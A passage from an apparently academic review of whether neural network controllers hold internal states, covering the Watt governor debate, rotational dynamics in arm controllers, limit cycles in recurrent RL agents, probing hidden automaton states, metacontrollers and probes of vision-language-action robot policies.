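Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The angle is briefly wrong after a sudden change, but so is the reading on a slow thermometer. The angle also meets both of Chalmers's criteria for content, since it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. But van Gelder could predict the results of any probe or intervention from his equations, without mentioning representation. Such experiments are better suited to finding out where a stable pattern comes from. The governor's steady angle lasts only while the engine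 turns the spindle. When the engine stops, only the length of the arms, the gearing and the linkage remain. Stable activity in a neural controller may depend on a body and a world in the same way.

### Reinforcement learning and representation

Philosophers known as radical enactivists extend van Gelder's conclusion to skilled movement. Erik Myin and Daniel Hutto hold that someone can chase and grasp a leaf swirling in the wind without representing it. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to argue against them.

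In the systems that Rusanen and colleagues describe, the agent estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from then on. A forward model predicts the state that each action would lead to, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value. The values and predictions stand in for outcomes that have not happened yet, so present contact with the leaf cannot replace them. Rusanen and colleagues add that enactivists usually attack a different kind of representation, the kind meant to describe the world correctly. A reinforcement learner's internal states succeed if acting on them brings reward.

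This is a good argument about agents that consult a forward model before acting, but many policies trained by reinforcement learning have no forward model. Their networks often estimate value, but the training algorithm uses that estimate to adjust the weights, and the action comes from a separate output. Rusanen and colleagues also allow that a fly may need no representations, because it has few actions to choose from and little delay in its senses. Whether a particular policy is more like an agent that plans with a forward model or more like the fly depends on what it learned in training.

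### Rotating activity in a network that controls an arm

Neuroscientists disagree about a related question in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its motor cortex rotates, meaning that two suitable weighted sums of the neurons' activity trace an arc or a circle when plotted against each other. Recurrent networks can produce such rotations without feedback from a body, and many researchers took this as a sign that the cortex generates the pattern for a movement by itself.

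Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested this interpretation on networks that control a model arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units, with recurrent connections within each layer, and received the arm's joint angles, joint speeds and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. Each network learned one of three tasks: holding the arm in place when a sudden load pushed it, reaching for a target after a cue, or following a target that moved at constant speed. The training algorithm calculated how each weight affected the arm's error and adjusted the weights to reduce it, rather than using trial and error or demonstrations.

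To measure rotation, the researchers reduced the activity to its six main components, x, and fitted the equation

x′ = Mx,

in which M may contain only rotations. In two dimensions, this means that x₁′ = −kx₂ and x₂′ = kx₁, whose solutions are circles. The R² of the fit shows how much of the change in activity a pure rotation explains.

They then trained new networks without recurrent connections, rather than cutting the connections in a trained network, which would probably have ruined its control of the arm. The new networks learned all three tasks, and their activity still rotated in the two tasks where the recurrent networks' activity had rotated. The table gives the R² for the layer that drives the muscles.

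| Task | With recurrent connections | Without recurrent connections |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the arm in place | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Reaching | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Following a moving target | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Sani and Shanechi (2021), in *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, point out that the activity of a network without recurrent connections can change over time only if its input does. Feedback from the arm provides that changing input. At the start of a reach, a joint gains speed before its angle has changed much, and it loses speed as the angle nears its final value. Speed plotted against angle therefore traces an arc. When the arm follows a target at constant speed, this relation no longer holds, and most of the rotation in neural activity disappears.

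Recurrent connections made the rotation stronger and faster. In reaching, the main rotation ran at 2.1 cycles per second with them and 1.4 without. But even in the recurrent networks, a linear model could predict the rotating activity from the network's inputs with an R² of 0.99. A probe that reads the stage of a reach from such a network may therefore add little to what we could learn from the arm. The same caution applies to the loops in the simulated rat's policy layers.

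Kalidindi and colleagues found rotations in the neural activity of monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which processes sensations from the body, as well as in their motor cortex. This fits the idea that feedback contributes to the pattern. But activity in the motor cortex changes 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, and feedback from the movement cannot explain that change. Rotation can come from the network, the body or both, so finding it does not show that a controller has any held state.

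### Loops in mazes and video games

The arm controllers without recurrent connections had no memory. Li and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent policies in agents that have memory and need it. One task was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent saw only its own square and the eight around it. The others came from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Each policy was a simple recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns what to keep and what to overwrite, or the newer Mamba architecture. Some policies learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and others by evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of the weights and move towards those that score better.

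Each time the agent reached the goal of a maze, it restarted the same maze with its hidden state h intact. It explored at first, then settled on a route and repeated it. Once it had settled, h went through the same sequence of values in every episode, tracing a closed loop. Li and colleagues found such loops across the tasks, designs and training methods they tried.

They interpret the loops as limit cycles. A limit cycle is a closed path that a system returns to after being pushed slightly off it. A frictionless pendulum has no limit cycle, because a push can permanently widen its swing. The system here is the agent together with its environment, so its state consists of the environment's state s and the agent's hidden state h.

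To test for attraction, the researchers ran two copies of the system that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured the gap δ between them at each step. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average rate at which the gap grows or shrinks over K steps:

λ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ ln(δₜ₊ₖ₊₁ / δₜ₊ₖ), summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

The intermediate gaps cancel, so λ depends only on the first and last:

λ = ln(δₜ₊ₖ / δₜ) / (K − 1), with k = K in the last gap.

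Li and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Over that many steps, λ is about −0.0046 if the gap shrinks from 0.001 to 0.00001, and about +0.0046 if it grows from 0.001 to 0.1. In the three combinations of task, design and training method for which they show results, the indicator was negative for trained networks and positive for random ones.

A negative indicator shows that small differences die out, but they would also die out if the system came to rest at a single point. The closed loop and the negative indicator are both needed to suggest a limit cycle. The comparison with random networks is also less informative than it looks, because a random network is unlikely to solve the maze and so would not receive the same regular sequence of observations. If a small disturbance to h leaves the agent's actions unchanged, both copies receive exactly the same observations, and the test measures only how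 quickly the difference in h dies out.

### What the resets explain

Li and colleagues' explanation for the loops begins with the resets. Each reset returns the agent to the same place, from which it takes the same route and sees the same squares, so the hidden state receives the same sequence of inputs in every episode. Suppose each step shrinks any difference between two hidden states to at most a fraction c of its size. Over an episode of T steps, the difference shrinks to at most cᵀ of its original size. With c = 0.9 and T = 20, at most about 12 percent remains after one episode and 0.2 percent after three, so the hidden state converges to the same loop wherever it starts.

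This reasoning is sound, but it makes the loop a less impressive discovery about the network, because any network that forgets differences in this way will fall into a loop if its inputs repeat. The proof also assumes that the inputs repeat, so it does not explain how the agent came to repeat its route.

Li and colleagues argue that the loops are still more than a by-product of the resets. They recorded the observations from one successful route and fed them repeatedly to a network, starting it from each of 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the resulting loops would have produced the wrong actions, so the agent would have left the route and stopped receiving those observations. Only a few groups of loops produced the right actions, and the researchers found such loops in trained networks but not in random ones.

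The experiment shows that resets are not enough unless the actions are also right, although that is close to saying that the network has to have learned the task. The more important result seems to be that the same observations led to different loops, depending on where h started. Differences between hidden states therefore do not always disappear, and the loop that h is on can carry information that the current observations do not.

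Bossfight and Bigfish provide further evidence that the loops depend on the environment. Enemies or other fish keep moving in these games, so the agent has to react to changes and rarely sees the same sequence twice. Its hidden state took much longer to settle after a disturbance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without episodes may lead to fixed points or chaotic activity instead of limit cycles.

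### Moving a route into memory

The hidden states also reflect which routes resemble each other. For each route, the researchers drew a map whose values fell with distance from the path, and they took the centre of the matching loop in h. They compared the maps with the centres using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each set of measurements, that correlate as strongly as possible. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. When the researchers instead used random hidden states generated to trigger the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after three pairs.

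But similar routes also lead past similar squares, and the random states in the comparison did not depend on any observations. The correlations therefore don't show how much of the match comes from the maze itself. An untrained network that received the same observations would be a better control.

An intervention on the GRU agents in the maze is much stronger evidence. Starting with an empty memory, an agent typically took about 250 steps to settle on its best route. When Li and colleagues gave it the hidden state from an agent that had already settled, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the directions in h that correlated most strongly with the routes and randomised the others. When they randomised those directions and kept the others, the agent again needed about 250 steps.

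This is good evidence of a held state. The nine squares visible at the start of an episode do not show the way to the goal, so the transplanted memory evidently supplied information the agent would otherwise have had to discover. A stricter test would transplant the memory of a different route in the same maze and check whether the agent took that route, even if it was longer.

The loop depends on both the network and the maze, and would stop without the regular inputs. But the information about the route is in the hidden state h, and a researcher can move it from one run to another. If someone tried this with the angle of the governor's arms, the spindle would push the arms back within moments.

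### Motifs shared by fifteen tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined whether a network uses the same stored structure for different skills, which the maze experiments do not show. They trained recurrent networks on 15 short tasks from the study of cognition. In MemoryPro, for example, the network sees a direction on a circle and, after it disappears, responds in the same direction, while in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input identifies the task throughout. The networks have no body, their outputs do not affect their inputs, and their training is supervised, with a correct output for every moment.

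The inputs stayed constant within each period of a trial, so the researchers could look for fixed points, states the network would stay in until the input changed. During the waiting period, the fixed points formed a ring, with a position for every direction. The network's position on the ring is a held state, because it preserves a direction that is no longer visible. The ring itself depends on the weights and the task input, and is available on every trial. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable structure of this kind a dynamical motif.

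To see whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually replaced one task's input with the other's:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

As α rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the ring for MemoryAnti moved smoothly into the ring for MemoryPro. Driscoll and colleagues take this to show that the two tasks use the same ring. A sudden jump would not have proved that the rings were different, because another way of mixing the inputs might have given a smooth path. Driscoll and colleagues also found shared motifs in much larger networks without noise, so a shortage of units does not seem to explain the sharing.

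They also tested for a common cause, as Evans's argument suggests, by damaging the networks. Silencing one cluster of units impaired the tasks with a delayed response and largely spared the others. Silencing another impaired the tasks that required an opposite response. This experiment is more informative than silencing half of the simulated rat's final layer, because the spared tasks show that the damage was specific. But the boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and in two of six examples the researchers had to silence two neighbouring clusters together. In networks whose units could take negative values, the motifs did not line up with individual units, so this method would have missed them.

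The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on only two tasks, DelayAnti, which requires an opposite response, and MemoryPro, which requires memory. They then froze the network and trained only a new task input of 256 numbers for MemoryAnti, which requires both. The network learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained on memory but never on an opposite response learned it much more slowly or failed.

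Evans predicted the same pattern for a speaker who understands new sentences by combining states she already has. Here the recurrent weights did not change during the new task, so they must already have contained the structure that made quick learning possible. This is better evidence for reusable stored states than the experiments on walking robots, but it comes from tasks with constant inputs. Driscoll and colleagues note that none of their networks learned limit cycles, and that looking for fixed points may not work when inputs change continuously, as they do for a controller with a body.

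### Traces of an earlier adaptation

In simulated arms, a controller with changing inputs can also retain structure, including structure that its ordinary movements do not reveal. If people adapt to a force that pushes the hand sideways, then practise without it until their movements are normal again, they adapt faster when the force returns. Psychologists call this savings.

Researchers reproduced savings, the faster relearning of something learned before, in 40 recurrent networks of 128 units each. The networks controlled a model arm using delayed feedback from vision and muscles. They first learned to reach normally, then learned to reach against a sideways force, relearned normal reaching, and faced the force again. After they relearned normal reaching, their sideways error was within 0.1 mm of its original value. Yet when the force returned, their errors were smaller from the start and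 shrank faster than the first time. No input indicated whether the force was present, and training changed only the recurrent weights during these phases, so the trace of the first adaptation must have been in those weights.

The researchers found a sign of this trace in the activity before each movement. Learning to resist the force shifted the average activity in one direction, and part of the shift remained after normal reaching had returned. When they pushed the activity further in that direction just before the networks' second round of learning, the force deflected the arm less. Pushing the activity the opposite way increased the deflection and could remove the savings completely. The pushes hardly changed the muscle commands before movement began. A comparison with equally large pushes in random directions would also be useful.

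An observer who tested only normal reaching could not tell a network that had been exposed to the force from one that had not. Ryle could still call the difference a disposition, since it appears when the force returns. But the experiment also supports Armstrong, because it revealed an actual difference inside the network that helps explain the disposition. A probe could detect this internal difference before the force returned.

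Larger networks also showed savings more often. About 80 percent of networks with 256 units did, but with fewer than 32 units, the proportion could fall almost to chance. A larger network apparently has more capacity to keep a trace of the old adaptation without disturbing normal reaching.

### Learning from reward and from correct answers

The arm controllers and the networks with shared motifs learned from errors that the training algorithm could calculate directly, while the maze agents learned from reward. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, compared the two kinds of training on the same tasks. In the main task, a recurrent network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered. After a delay, it had to report whether that signal was positive or negative. Some networks learned from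 reward, using PPO, and others learned from the correct answers.

The researchers then held the signals constant for a long time to see where the activity settled. Networks trained on correct answers nearly always settled at a fixed point. Those trained by reward often settled into quasi-periodic activity, which combines several rhythms in a pattern that never exactly repeats. This was most common when the signals were weak and ambiguous. Both signals were constant and there was no body, so these oscillations must have come from the network itself, unlike the rotations in an arm controller without recurrent connections.

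When Kononov and colleagues drew the starting weights from a wider range, oscillations became much more common in the networks trained by reward but hardly changed in those given supervised training. The oscillations therefore depended on the starting weights as well as on reward. Kononov and colleagues suggest that exploration during reinforcement learning preserves activity that supervised training removes, but their two training methods differ in more than exploration. They also report that oscillations go together with better performance. This correlation does not show that the oscillations help, and a more direct test would be to damp them in a trained network and measure its accuracy.

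The difference affects how these networks can be probed. If the activity settles at a fixed point, a probe that can read the signal at one moment can also read it at the next. If the activity keeps oscillating, a probe trained at one moment may fail a few steps later, even though the network still holds the information. Behaviour cloning is supervised training, so a cloned policy and one trained by reward might store the same fact so differently that a probe designed for one would miss it in the other.

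## Test tasks with a known hidden structure

When a probe fails on a walking robot, the policy may lack the information, or the researchers may have chosen a label the policy doesn't need. Allchin built tasks that make it easier to tell which, because the reward depends on a hidden state that the researcher knows exactly at every step. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) instead built each task as a series of smaller goals, and trained a second network to switch a policy from one goal to the next.

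### A machine with two states

Allchin's hidden state belongs to a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed rules for moving between them. One of the simplest tracks parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone, so after 1, 0, 1, 1 the machine is in "odd".

At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the next symbol. Otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent observes the symbols, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain, but never the machine's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in "even" and 0 otherwise.

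An agent that knows the state is certain to win if it controls the last step, and wins half the time if it doesn't. The best possible success rate is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Allchin calculates the best possible win rate for each automaton by working backwards from the last step, and reports reward as a share of that rate. When the best rate is 0.75, random play wins half the time and so scores 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67.

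To do better than random play on a parity task, an agent has to know whether it has seen an even number of 1s so far, which it cannot tell from the latest symbol alone. If its recurrent network carries that fact from step to step, it has a held state. The rule for updating the fact would be stored in the weights.

### Four instruments

Before probing any agent, Allchin checked whether its type of network could represent the state. This supervised capacity check trained the same type of network to predict the correct state at every step. A GRU did so perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so if a GRU trained by reward fails to encode the state, the architecture is not the cause. A plain transformer scored only 54 percent on long parity sequences, close to chance, so a failed probe on a transformer would be weak evidence about the effect of reward.

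The main method is on-policy probing, in which a linear probe predicts the true state from the agent's activations during its own rollouts. Allchin reports the probe gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus the share of the most common state, and recovery, which rescales that gap. Off-policy probing uses the same frozen network, but the symbols come from uniform random play.

The last method is to edit the agent's internal state along the direction the probe found. In the parity task, changing "even" to "odd" just before the final step should change the agent's choice from 0 to 1. Allchin counts how often an edit changes the agent's preferred action to the one given by the automaton's rules, and compares this with random edits.

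### When reward alone was enough

Allchin compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, the fairly weak A2C and the stronger PPO, on parity and on a task where the symbols spell out a binary number and the agent wins if the final number is divisible by 3. The hidden state in the second task is the remainder so far. The table gives averages over five training runs of a GRU when every action received credit for the final reward.

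| Task | Algorithm | Share of best possible reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Divisible by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Divisible by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |

A2C did no better than random play, which scores 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on divisibility by 3, and the probe found almost nothing. PPO produced a state the probe could read on both tasks, but its probe gaps were smaller than those of the supervised networks, which were about 0.46 and 0.60. Training A2C five times as long raised its reward on divisibility by 3 to 0.95 and its probe gap to 0.34, but changed nothing on parity.

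Larger divisors made the state harder to learn. With longer PPO training, the probe gap for divisibility by 3 was about the same as in agents that Allchin had also trained to predict the true state. For divisibility by 11, it was less than a third as large, and the agents earned only 46% of the best possible reward.

Allchin attributes much of the difficulty to whether the task is a permutation automaton, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same state. This can be checked from the automaton's rules before any training. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. A machine that records only whether the last symbol was 0 is not, because a 0 always leads to the same state. An agent can track that machine from the latest symbol alone, but to track parity it must use every symbol since the start.

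This may also explain why agents learn parity so poorly from reward. Once the environment draws one random symbol, "even" and "odd" are equally likely whatever the agent did earlier. If the agent's later actions do not respond to the symbols, an early action can affect the reward only when the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Allchin offers this only as a candidate explanation, because the argument does not apply to an agent that has begun to react to later symbols.

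To test the pattern, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton counted as a failure if the average recovery was below 0.5. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the other 50. Being a permutation automaton therefore helps predict failure, but other automata can also fail.

A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of these 106 automata, so a complicated encoding does not seem to be the usual reason for the failures. The agents' behaviour mostly agrees with the probe results, since they reached 0.85 of the best possible reward on only two of the 106 automata. An agent can do well without a readable state, but this was rare in these tasks.

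On divisibility by 5, Allchin made the state easier to observe by adding a symbol that identified the current state 10 percent of the time and was random noise otherwise. Average reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90 of the best possible, and the probe gap rose from 0.14 to 0.38. The network had already been capable of representing the state, but it had often failed to learn to do so from the final reward alone.

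### Agents that stay in a few states

An agent's own behaviour can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose that an automaton has five states, and that the network distinguishes A from B but treats C, D and E alike. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The agent spends 50 percent of its time in A, 41 percent in B and 3 percent in each of the others. A probe can get A and B right, and always guess C for the rest. Its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.03 = 0.94, so

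recovery = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

If random play visits all five states equally often, the same network allows an accuracy of only 0.60, and

recovery = (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

The network has not changed, but the agent rarely visits the states that the network confuses, which hides the errors. Subtracting the share of the most common state does not solve this, because the agent divides most of its time between two states. Averaging the accuracies for each state would reveal the problem, since that average is 0.60 in both cases. Allchin also reports this measure.

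The effect was modest in the 153 automata. Ten passed on the agents' own rollouts but failed on random play, while four did the opposite. On divisibility by 5, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93 percent of the states on average, so the main problem was that they visited some states very rarely.

Random play also has a drawback as a test, because it can put a network in situations that the trained agent would rarely reach and may not need to represent to perform well. The on-policy score is more relevant to how an agent produces its usual behaviour, and the off-policy score to whether its representation would persist if circumstances changed. Probing a walking robot only while it walks well provides only the first kind of evidence.

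### A readable state without a skill

Some of Allchin's agents encoded the state and still played badly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62, but the agents earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward. The agents also did badly on an automaton that checks the digits of a barcode number, but the probe gap there was only 0.03, a difference between the two failures that could not have been seen from reward alone.

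Evidence from the edits is mixed on whether such agents use what they encode. Allchin tested the edits on five agents trained on a similar task, in which the sequence had to end in 101. They produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random edits. Three agents were above the random level and two were not. So the same training procedure can produce a readable state that affects the agent's choices in one run but has no visible effect in another.

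The edits worked better on seven agents that had also learned to predict the true state. In these agents, the edits produced the predicted action in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random edits.

In a preliminary experiment, Allchin gave a similar task to the language model Qwen2.5-3B. Before any reinforcement learning, a probe could already read the remainder after division by 7 with an accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14. Probing the trained model would therefore reveal little about what it had learned from reward. In one run, training later collapsed and reward fell to 0.06 of the best possible, well below random play, but a probe could still read the remainder with an accuracy of 0.78.

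### Routes made of smaller goals

Kobayashi and colleagues studied longer stretches of behaviour. Their agents have to visit coloured squares in a given order while avoiding walls. In one version, the agent moves one square at a time on a 7 × 7 grid. In the other, it is a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, and controls eight joints. The hidden structure is the series of subgoals, such as "go to blue", then "go to red".

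A base model first learned by imitation, predicting the next action and observation in recordings of expert agents. The model was a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

On the grid, linear probes on the base model's middle and later layers identified the expert's current subgoal with about 50 percent accuracy. Guessing among the four possible subgoals would give about 25 percent. A perfect score was impossible because an expert's first steps towards one colour may be the same as its first steps towards another. The probe assigned a higher probability to the right subgoal as the expert's route made that subgoal clearer.

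### How one controller produces a long stretch of behaviour

To steer the base model, Kobayashi and colleagues froze its weights and inserted a controller between two of its layers. The controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at each step:

e ← e + Ue

The lower layers of the base model turn the latest observation into activations e, the controller adds Ue, and the upper layers turn the result into an action. The action changes the agent's surroundings, which produces a new observation and a new e. The controller then applies the same U to the new e, so it adds a different Ue at every step.

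A simplified case shows how this could keep an agent on course. Suppose that one number in e gives the direction to blue, another gives the direction to red, and a third determines where the agent heads. A matrix that adds the first number to the third will make the agent head for blue. It adds −3 when blue is three squares to the left, and +1 if the agent overshoots and blue is now one square to the right. The matrix stays the same throughout, while the base model locates blue and moves the legs. The learned controllers are probably less tidy than this, but they have the same form.

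Kobayashi and colleagues first trained one controller for each subgoal, using the correct labels. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the agent had a high success rate on tasks that were longer than any in the recordings and had subgoals in new orders. The controllers worked best near the middle of the base model, although probes could still read the subgoal close to the output. By the later layers, the network has presumably already turned much of the subgoal into a particular action, so changing a state may work poorly even where probes read it best.

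### How a controller learns when to stop

The next step was to do without the labels. Kobayashi and colleagues added a metacontroller, a second network that reads the base model's activations and generates the controllers. It keeps a code z of eight numbers, and a decoder turns z into the matrix U. At each step, an encoder proposes a new code z̃, and a switching gate β between 0 and 1 determines how much of it to accept:

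zₜ = β z̃ₜ + (1 − β) zₜ₋₁

The gate β is the controller's termination condition. The old code stays and the agent continues towards the same subgoal while β is near 0, but when β is near 1, the new code replaces the old one and a new stretch of behaviour begins.

During training, the metacontroller has to help the frozen base model predict the expert's actions. The encoder can use the whole recording, including the expert's later actions, because the expert's aim may not be clear at first. But the gate can use only the present and past, so that it still works when there is no recording.

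The training loss also penalizes the information in each proposed code. A useful proposal incurs this penalty, but one that the gate ignores can be pure noise, which incurs none. The model therefore predicts the actions well with the smallest penalty when it sends one useful code at the start of each subgoal and keeps it until the expert moves on to the next.

The metacontroller learned to do this without labels. In the example runs that Kobayashi and colleagues show, the gate stays near 0 for long periods and jumps to nearly 1 when the expert's subgoal changes. The loss did not explicitly require such abrupt switching.

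They also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in new situations. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour, and inserted them at step 30 of runs with a different layout. The ant then reached the intended colour in 36 percent of runs, up from 23 percent without the insertion. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the success rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. This is some evidence that codes keep their meaning, but the ant still failed in most runs. The codes came from random samples, so some may have been poor examples of their subgoal.

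### Choosing subgoals instead of movements

For the final experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a new policy that chooses a code whenever the gate requires one. They trained this policy by reinforcement learning and froze everything else. They call the method internal reinforcement learning because the policy's actions are changes to the base model's activations.

The agent received a reward only if it completed the entire task. On the grid, the task had six subgoals in a row, while the recordings had at most three. Choosing among four subgoals six times gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so random choices would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts if every controller reached its target.

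Ordinary reinforcement learning, which explores by varying single movements, was tested on the same pretrained base model for comparison. Before training, only about one in a million attempts succeeded, too few to learn from. The method failed to learn within a million episodes, while internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments.

The length of each stretch also matters. When the researchers forced the gate to accept a new code at every step, the agent had a fairly high success rate at first but did not improve. It is much harder to tell which choice earned the reward when the agent makes one at every step than when it makes six in the whole task.

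The comparison gives internal reinforcement learning some advantages. The metacontroller had additional training on clean expert recordings before it received any reward, and the tasks consist of exactly the kind of subgoals it is designed to find. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves advise caution because the setting is so controlled.

### Was the skill already there?

Much of the skill that the "go to blue" controller uses must have been in the base model already, rather than added by the controller. On the grid, each controller for a labelled subgoal consists of two 256 × 16 matrices, or 8,192 numbers, which is small compared with the network it steers. The ant's controllers are larger, but each is also a single linear step, and the frozen layers have to coordinate eight joints. The ant also sometimes reached the intended colour without any help. On the grid, training the base model for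 longer generally led to controllers that coped better with new tasks.

The ability to stop less clearly comes from the base model. The gate has its own weights, learned afterwards. It reads the base model's activations, which may already have contained the information that a subgoal was complete, but using that information to switch controllers is new. In Policy Dissection, a person at a keyboard decided when to switch.

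Kobayashi and colleagues compared their frozen base model with one trained jointly with the metacontroller. The jointly trained model usually switched only once, at the start, and internal reinforcement learning then failed. They conclude that pretraining gives the base model a representation that matches the subgoals. But for the ant, the jointly trained model also started from pretrained weights. Its failure shows that further training can undo or bypass a useful representation, but it doesn't show where the frozen model's skill came from.

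Kobayashi and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which is to train the same controllers on a frozen base model with random weights. These controllers would very likely fail, since an untrained model cannot make the ant walk. That would confirm that the base model supplies the walking, but not that it had stored anything about going to blue.

A better experiment would train a new base model on recordings in which agents pass blue squares but never head for one. The researchers would then train a new controller for blue with the same demonstrations and amount of training as before. If the new controller worked as well as the original, a controller could add the goal of going to blue to a more general ability to walk to places. If it did much worse while the controllers for other colours still worked, the original controller had probably relied on something about going to blue that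 was already in the base model's weights.

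## What probes read in vision-language-action robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements. The same weights are used for many tasks and objects, so these models are a natural place to look for structure that several skills share. The instruction also allows a new kind of experiment, in which researchers keep the scene the same, change the instruction, and check whether the activations and the behaviour both change.

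### How these policies are built and trained

Most VLAs are built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. An image encoder turns each patch of the camera image into a vector, called a token, and the words of the instruction become tokens too. A transformer then processes all the tokens together. The image encoder and the transformer form the model's backbone.

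The models differ in how they produce movements. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, generates each action as seven tokens, as a language model generates text. Each token selects one of 256 values for one part of the movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 adds a second network, called an action expert, that takes the backbone's activations as input. It produces a chunk of several movements at once, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has a similar division. In such a model, a probe may easily read a fact from the backbone even though that fact has no effect on the action expert's output.

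Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* that this training doesn't require a policy to estimate reward, progress or the chance of success. Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations by behaviour cloning, without reward. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) call this "policy-based RL" in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* because they count behaviour cloning as a special case of it.

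OpenVLA also works only from the current image and instruction, so it can have recurring states but not held ones.

### Predicting how the scene will change

Molinari and colleagues asked whether OpenVLA encodes how its surroundings are about to change. They averaged the model's image tokens at each moment into one vector e, and trained probes on the activations of four layers to predict the change in that vector K steps later:

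Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

The data came from 400 episodes of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. On test data, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 when predicting one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 when predicting thirty steps ahead, depending on the group of tasks. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

The higher scores at thirty steps do not show that the model predicts the distant future better. The target contains −e(t), so a probe can do well by predicting that unusual values will drift back towards the average. Suppose that one number in e varies equally at both times and that its present and future values have correlation ρ. The best linear prediction of the change from the present value alone has

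R² = (1 − ρ) / 2.

One step ahead, ρ might be 0.9, which gives an R² of 0.05. If ρ has fallen to 0, R² is 0.5, even though the probe contains no information about robots.

A probe trained on e(t) can also use this, so it is the right baseline. Probes trained on OpenVLA's activations outperformed it in all four task groups and at every horizon. The model's layers therefore add predictive information, though they add less in an early version of OpenVLA and in versions trained further on LIBERO.

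This information could still be much less than a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. In recordings of a task, a gripper that has closed on a bowl usually lifts it, and a probe can learn that regularity. A world model would also have to predict what would happen if the gripper opened instead. Molinari and colleagues did not compare different actions from the same state or edit any activations.

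### Reading the likelihood of success

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how a run would end. Their label for step t of a successful run of length T was

v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t),

and every step of a failed run had the label 0. The last step of a success therefore scores 1, and a step fifty earlier scores about 0.61. The data held 311,719 frames from 1,400 runs of tasks in LIBERO-Goal, one of the benchmark's four groups. For the stricter test, the researchers left out whole tasks when they trained the probe.

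| What the probe reads | R² on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| π0.5, image encoder | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, image encoder | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image model) | 0.51 |
| CLIP (general image and text model) | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.39 |
| The robot's own body readings | 0.11 |
| Elapsed progress through the run | 0.03 |

The score of 0.03 shows that the probes rely on more than elapsed time. The random projection is a much more demanding baseline. It mixes its input with fixed, untrained random weights, yet it reaches about 70 percent of the R² of the best VLA features. Much of the information the probe needs must therefore be present in the data before any learned processing. Successful and failed runs probably look different in ways that even a random projection preserves, such as whether a plate has moved.

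Learned features explain some of the variance that the random projection leaves unexplained. π0.5 accounts for (0.55 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 26 percent of it, and DINOv2, a general-purpose image model rather than a robot policy, accounts for about 20 percent. The best features of π0.5 and OpenVLA on unseen tasks also came from their image encoders. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from good visual features, and the table provides little evidence that the policies learned about success by imitating actions.

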